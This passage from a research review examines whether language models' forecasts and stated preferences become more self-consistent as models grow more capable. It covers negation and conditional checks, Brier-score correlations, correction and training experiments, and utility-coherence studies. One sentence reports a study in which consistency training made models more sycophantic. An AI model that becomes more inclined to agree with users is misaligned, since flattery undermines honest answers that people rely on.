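The restriction may depend on whether reasoning is on. Wasson and colleagues read GPT-5.2's token probabilities at temperature 1 with reasoning off, which they could not have done if Microsoft's list applied in every mode. The documentation Akimitsu cites dates from April 2026, before the GPT-6 models, so it can't show how those models behave.

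The table summarises Akimitsu's account, together with Google's advice on Gemini 3.

| Models | What a temperature setting does |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models | Causes an error on OpenAI's service; OpenRouter accepts it but, by Akimitsu's account, it has no effect |
| DeepSeek R1 on DeepSeek's service | Has no effect and causes no error |
| Gemini 3 | Works, but Google recommends leaving it at 1 |
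| Claude without extended thinking, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 | Works |

Results at "temperature 0" can be hard to interpret. In a pilot at that setting, DeepSeek R1 changed its final answer in about one case in five. Akimitsu later sent it the same problem twice. Both answers were correct, but the written derivations differed, and one chain of thought was about 13% longer than the other.

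Akimitsu takes this as confirmation that R1 ignores the temperature setting, as DeepSeek's documentation states. But the documentation covers DeepSeek's own service, and in the main study Akimitsu used R1 through another host, Novita, which might handle the setting differently. Rounding could also have caused the differences. Two runs at one temperature are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test would be to run R1 many times at temperatures 0 and 1 and see whether its answers vary more at 1.

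Other studies may also report temperatures that were not applied. Pan and colleagues list temperature 0 for the commercial models in their main results, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning on, but that model may not have used the setting. This does not affect their comparison of two temperatures, which covers only open models. Gu and Chen report temperature 0 for GPT-5.4, but the setting may have applied only when reasoning was off.

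Users of these models can still change how much the model reasons, through OpenAI's reasoning setting or the "thinking level" in Gemini 3. They can also average several runs without controlling the temperature.

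## Whether consistency follows capability

If more capable models contradict themselves less, consistency could serve as an early measure of quality for forecasts that nobody can grade yet. The evidence is mixed. Better forecasters tend to break some consistency rules less often, but for other rules the link is weak or absent. Making forecasts more consistent does not reliably make them more accurate.

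### Ten checks and two measures

Paleka and colleagues ran the most direct test, comparing the consistency of forecasts with their accuracy. They tested GPT-4o (two snapshots), GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Six of these models answered once with only a number and once after a chain of thought. A model counts as a separate forecaster for each way it answered.

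The prediction markets Metaculus and Manifold supplied 242 questions, and a language model wrote another 1,000 from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended, so Paleka and colleagues could calculate each forecaster's Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes (coded 0 or 1). Lower scores are better. GPT-4o then turned the questions into related sets. Most forecasters answered 500 sets for each of ten checks, but o1-preview answered only 50 because of the cost.

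The main measure of a violation is the profit that a trader can guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The trader moves these prices to about 44.9% and 55.1%, which add up to 100%. For each of the two questions, the trader then earns the logarithm of the new probability of what happened divided by the old one:

- If the event happens, the profit is ln(0.4495/0.5) + ln(0.4495/0.4) = −0.1065 + 0.1166 = 0.0101.
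- If it does not happen, the profit is ln(0.5505/0.5) + ln(0.5505/0.6) = 0.0962 − 0.0861 = 0.0101.

The 0.4 in the first line is the old probability that the opposite would not happen. The trader loses on one bet and gains slightly more on the other, making about one cent either way. This pair of forecasts sets the threshold for failing any of the ten checks.

Paleka and colleagues also used a second measure, which they call frequentist. It imagines a forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often the event happens. Such a forecaster would make small random errors, and the measure compares a violation with the size of those errors. For negation it is, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

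|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))

where a and b are the two forecasts. The pair 50% and 60% scores 0.14, and the pair 89% and 1% scores 0.30, since random errors should be smaller near 0 and 100%.

### Which violations go with worse forecasts

The table shows the correlation between each forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The first figure is based on the trader's profit, and the one in brackets is based on the frequentist measure. P is the forecast probability.

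| Check | Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 (0.67) | −0.36 (−0.13) |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same forecast | 0.57 (0.61) | 0.13 (0.24) |
| Implication | If A guarantees B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 (0.52) | 0.21 (0.30) |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 (0.25) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 (0.72) | 0.54 (0.71) |
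| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 (0.24) | −0.24 (−0.31) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 (0.67) | 0.63 (0.77) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 (0.87) | 0.71 (0.69) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 (0.71) | 0.75 (0.69) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 (0.77) | −0.11 (0.06) |
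| All ten | | 0.62 (0.85) | 0.49 (0.66) |

The two strongest headline correlations, 0.92 for the conditional check and 0.85 for all ten checks together, both come from the market questions and use different measures. On the news questions, they fall to 0.71 and 0.66. The correlation for negation changes sign, from 0.60 on the market questions to −0.36 on the news questions.

These correlations are imprecise because the plots include only 14 forecasters for the market questions and 12 for the news questions. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for 0.92 runs from about 0.76 to 0.97, and the interval for −0.36 runs from about −0.77 to 0.27. The second interval includes zero, so the negation result is not evidence that better forecasters contradict themselves more. The true intervals are wider, because several forecasters are the same model prompted in two ways. The 0.92 is also the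 highest of 40 correlations for individual checks, so it probably overstates the true relationship. The results for the conditional checks are still the most convincing, because their correlations are about 0.7 or higher on both sets of questions and both measures.

Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because they thought including such poor forecasters would exaggerate the correlation. One of those left out was Llama 3.1 8B without a chain of thought. A later training cutoff can improve a model's Brier score without making it a better reasoner.

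General ability could make a model both more consistent and more accurate, and Paleka and colleagues say that it explains part of the correlation between the two. For comparison, they calculated how well errors on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, predict the Brier score. The correlation was 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions, lower than the correlation between consistency on all ten checks and the Brier score. If ability as measured by MMLU were the only link between consistency and accuracy, consistency could not correlate with the Brier score more strongly than MMLU does. The correlation of 0.85 for consistency therefore suggests that it carries some information about accuracy that MMLU doesn't. But MMLU measures ability imperfectly, and with so few forecasters the gap between 0.55 and 0.85 could be partly chance.

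Comparing answers within a single model avoids this problem. Potash did this for seven recent models and found that their less consistent answers were also less accurate.

### Why some checks may predict accuracy better

A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the conditional check, the double conditional check (where 50% would have to equal 12.5%), and the "but" check (where 50% would have to equal 100%). On the news questions, these three checks have the highest correlations with accuracy when violations are measured by the trader's profit.

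This may not be a coincidence. An uninformed forecaster can do well on the other seven checks by staying near 50%, because such forecasts seldom violate them badly. To satisfy the remaining three, it has to give suitably low probabilities to narrow events, which also improves its Brier score. Paleka and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not account for the "and" check, which correlates well with accuracy even though the 50% forecaster passes it.

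### A reasoning model that often failed

Paleka and colleagues describe o1-mini as one of the best reasoning models at the time, but it had a high failure rate on most checks. The table shows its failure rate on each check, measured by the trader's profit. The last column comes from a separate part of the study, in which GPT-4o-mini answered news questions without a chain of thought.

| Check | o1-mini, market | o1-mini, news | GPT-4o-mini, news |
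|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 27% |
| Implication | 27% | 18% | 10% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 38% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 20% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 13% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 75% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 88% |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 85% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 27% |

On the news questions, o1-mini failed more often than GPT-4o-mini on seven checks and less often on three. Those three are the only ones that a forecaster that always answered 50% would fail. GPT-4o-mini may therefore have looked consistent on the other seven partly because its forecasts were less varied or closer to 50%. The two parts of the study may have used different numbers of question sets, but most of the gaps are large.

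These results are from 2024, on a model now several generations old. They also don't separate random variation from lasting contradictions. In GPT-5.1's forecasts, about 85% of the squared negation violation was random, so averaging several runs might have made o1-mini look much better on negation.

### Correcting forecasts to make them consistent

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, correcting a forecaster's contradictions might make its forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program takes a question, writes the related questions for one check, and gets a forecast for each. It then finds the consistent prices that a trader would choose, such as 44.9% and 55.1% in the earlier example, and returns the corrected forecast for the original question.

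A single correction does not guarantee consistency, because the program corrects each forecast using a different related question. Suppose the model gives a question 50%, a paraphrase of it 60%, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 70%. The program uses the second forecast to correct the first to about 55%, but it uses the third to correct the second to about 65%, so the two still differ. Repeating the procedure brings the forecasts closer together, but the cost rises quickly. Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question, so they tested only a few combinations.

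The next table gives average violations on news questions, measured by the trader's profit, and the Brier score.

| Forecaster | Negation | Paraphrase | Expected evidence | Conditional | All ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, uncorrected | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, one round | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.085 | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Negation, four rounds | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
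| Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase, four rounds | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence, four rounds | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every correction reduced violations of the rule it targeted, but Paleka and colleagues conclude that the benefits did not reliably extend to other rules or to accuracy. Similarly, Fluri and colleagues had found that prompting the models to check negations did not help with paraphrases.

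The corrections had different effects, however. Correcting for negation cut negation violations by almost 90% after four rounds but made the Brier score about 9% worse. It also raised the average violation over all ten checks by half. Violations of "but" and the two conditional rules all grew, which would make sense if the corrected forecasts had drifted towards 50%. Possibly GPT-4o-mini forecast the negated questions badly and the correction mixed those errors into its original forecasts, but this is a guess. Drift also doesn't obviously explain why violations of "and" and "and-or" grew.

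Correcting for expected evidence reduced the average violation on all ten checks and improved the Brier score by about 6%. Part of this gain may come from averaging, because each correction combines several forecasts. This may also apply to the paraphrase correction, which averages the two forecasts in log-odds. The study reports no error bars for these Brier scores, so the small improvements may be due to chance.

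### Training on outcomes and training on consistency

Training changes the model itself, so it could improve consistency more generally than a correction does. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 8B on about 52,000 questions written from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They rewarded the model for accurate answers and for giving those answers suitable probabilities, but not for consistency.

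They then ran the ten checks on the model before and after training, using questions that resolve by 2028. Violations measured by the trader's profit fell on nine of the ten checks. The largest falls were 75% on the "and" check and 67% on implication, but negation violations rose by 46%. By the frequentist measure, violations fell on seven checks and rose on three.

The paper's main text gives overall improvements of 44% and 19% on the two measures, but a table in its appendix gives 15% and 4%, which match the average of the table's ten rows. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that training on outcomes reduces violations even when nobody targets them. That is true on average, but the effect is modest and does not extend to negation.

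Training made the model considerably more accurate, but its violations fell by only 15% on the conditional check and 3% on the double conditional one. By the frequentist measure, violations on both checks hardly changed. Consistency on conditional forecasts can therefore correlate strongly with accuracy across forecasters without improving much when one forecaster becomes more accurate.

Andrews proposes penalising inconsistency directly during training. The proposal uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a trader can guarantee a profit against a set of forecasts if and only if no single probability distribution fits them all. The penalty is the guaranteed profit per dollar of bets, the measure Andrews and Sarkar used for GPT-OSS-120B. For forecasts of 50% and 60% on an event and its opposite, the trader sells half of a $1 bet on each, collects 55 cents, and pays out 50 cents whatever happens,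 so the penalty is 0.05.

Like any consistency check, the penalty cannot distinguish good forecasts from terrible ones if both sets are consistent. Andrews therefore recommends using it alongside other training signals, but reports no experiment with it.

Pres and colleagues also want to train models for consistency, and they combine it with an ordinary training goal to rule out trivial solutions. In one version, training maximises

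L + λ × φ

where L is higher when the model matches correct answers or earns other rewards, φ is the average consistency of its answers to related questions, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Without L, a model could earn full marks on paraphrases by giving every question the same answer. Pres and colleagues also cite a study in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user.

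Yuan and colleagues improved both consistency and accuracy when they reconciled GPT-5.1's forecasts, but they rewarded accuracy as well as consistency, so the result does not show that consistency alone improves forecasts.

### Consistent preferences and general ability

The broadest claim that consistency follows capability concerns preferences rather than forecasts. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open and five proprietary models which of two outcomes they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, then combined the answers.

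They then tested whether one ranking could explain each model's choices. Their method gives every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, and lets that number vary randomly around an average. If μ is the average and σ² the variance, the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. The researchers estimated the utilities from some choices and used them to predict others. These predictions were more accurate for models with higher MMLU scores.

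More capable models also violated transitivity less often. The share of triples whose preferences formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for coin tosses. A third test used uncertain outcomes, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. The utility of that outcome should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The gap between the two shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.68.

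Cycles may have become rarer partly because models choose less randomly, rather than because their logic is better. Suppose a model has one fixed ranking but follows it in each comparison with probability q. The chance of a cycle among three outcomes is then q(1 − q), which is 9% when q is 90% and about 1% when q is 99%. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models also made more decisive choices, so their cycle rate would have fallen even if no model had any lasting contradictions. Less randomness would also make new choices easier to predict from a single ranking.

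### What happens when the options change slightly

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) challenges the claim that preferences become more coherent with scale. For each of 100 outcomes from the same collection, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three less desirable variations and three more desirable ones. A ladder of outcomes about an endangered species, for instance, might run from weak protection to a full recovery. GPT-5.5 then checked that each ladder was in the right order.

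Each model compared all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair at temperature 0. A more desirable version should win at least as often as a less desirable one against the same statement. If the win rates are 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90%, the model fails because the rate drops from 50% to 48%. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 models passed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
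|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle model was the most consistent of the three, whether reasoning was on or off, so consistency did not rise steadily with size. Reasoning made all three more consistent, and GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning was more consistent than GPT-5.4 without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make them more coherent, but they did not test this.

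The models could recognise the right order. When GPT-5.4 directly compared two versions from the same ladder, it chose the better one 99% of the time, even without reasoning. A dip in its win rates therefore suggests a cycle, in which the model prefers the improved version to the original, the original to a third statement, and that statement to the improved version.

But a little random variation can make a well-ordered set of preferences fail the test, since one fewer win in 20 is enough. A model can also pass without responding to the changes, since level win rates never dip. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, and unusually flat win rates. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 models less likely to show a statistically clear rise in win rates along a ladder, although it made their choices easier to predict from the version's position. So the gains from reasoning probably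 come from both better ordering and less response to the changes.

Mazeika and colleagues' finding may still hold in a narrower form despite this criticism. They compared a wide range of models on mostly unrelated outcomes, where one option often wins easily. Ajayi and colleagues compared mainly recent models on small changes, where contradictions are easier to expose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven newer models predicted their held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Averages for individual models ranged from 93.4% to 95.6%, and Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as GPT-5.4-mini. A single ranking therefore still describes simple choices well, but this test leaves little room for more capable models to do better.

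Numerical judgments may be harder to reconcile. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that the person would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested relations like this and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers.

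Another criticism is that forced choices can create preferences that a model would not otherwise express. Mazeika and colleagues had inferred that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the country comparisons using a scale that included "No preference", and GPT-4o chose that option for every pair. Without that option, it again favoured some countries.

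Forced choices are standard in behavioural economics, and the usual defence is that indifference appears as an even split between the two options. Combining both orders of the options helps, because a model that always picks "A" when indifferent ends up at 50%. But this doesn't explain why GPT-4o's choices favoured particular countries when it had no neutral option. That result casts doubt on what forced choices reveal about a model's values, but it doesn't show whether those choices become more consistent as models improve.

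### More search in a chess engine

In Fluri and colleagues' tests of the chess engine Leela, searching eight times as many positions, with nothing else changed, reduced consistency failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. If that rate continued, cutting failures a hundredfold would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as much search. Language models may improve at a different rate, but the results show that contradictions can become steadily rarer and still persist in a system that plays far better than any human.
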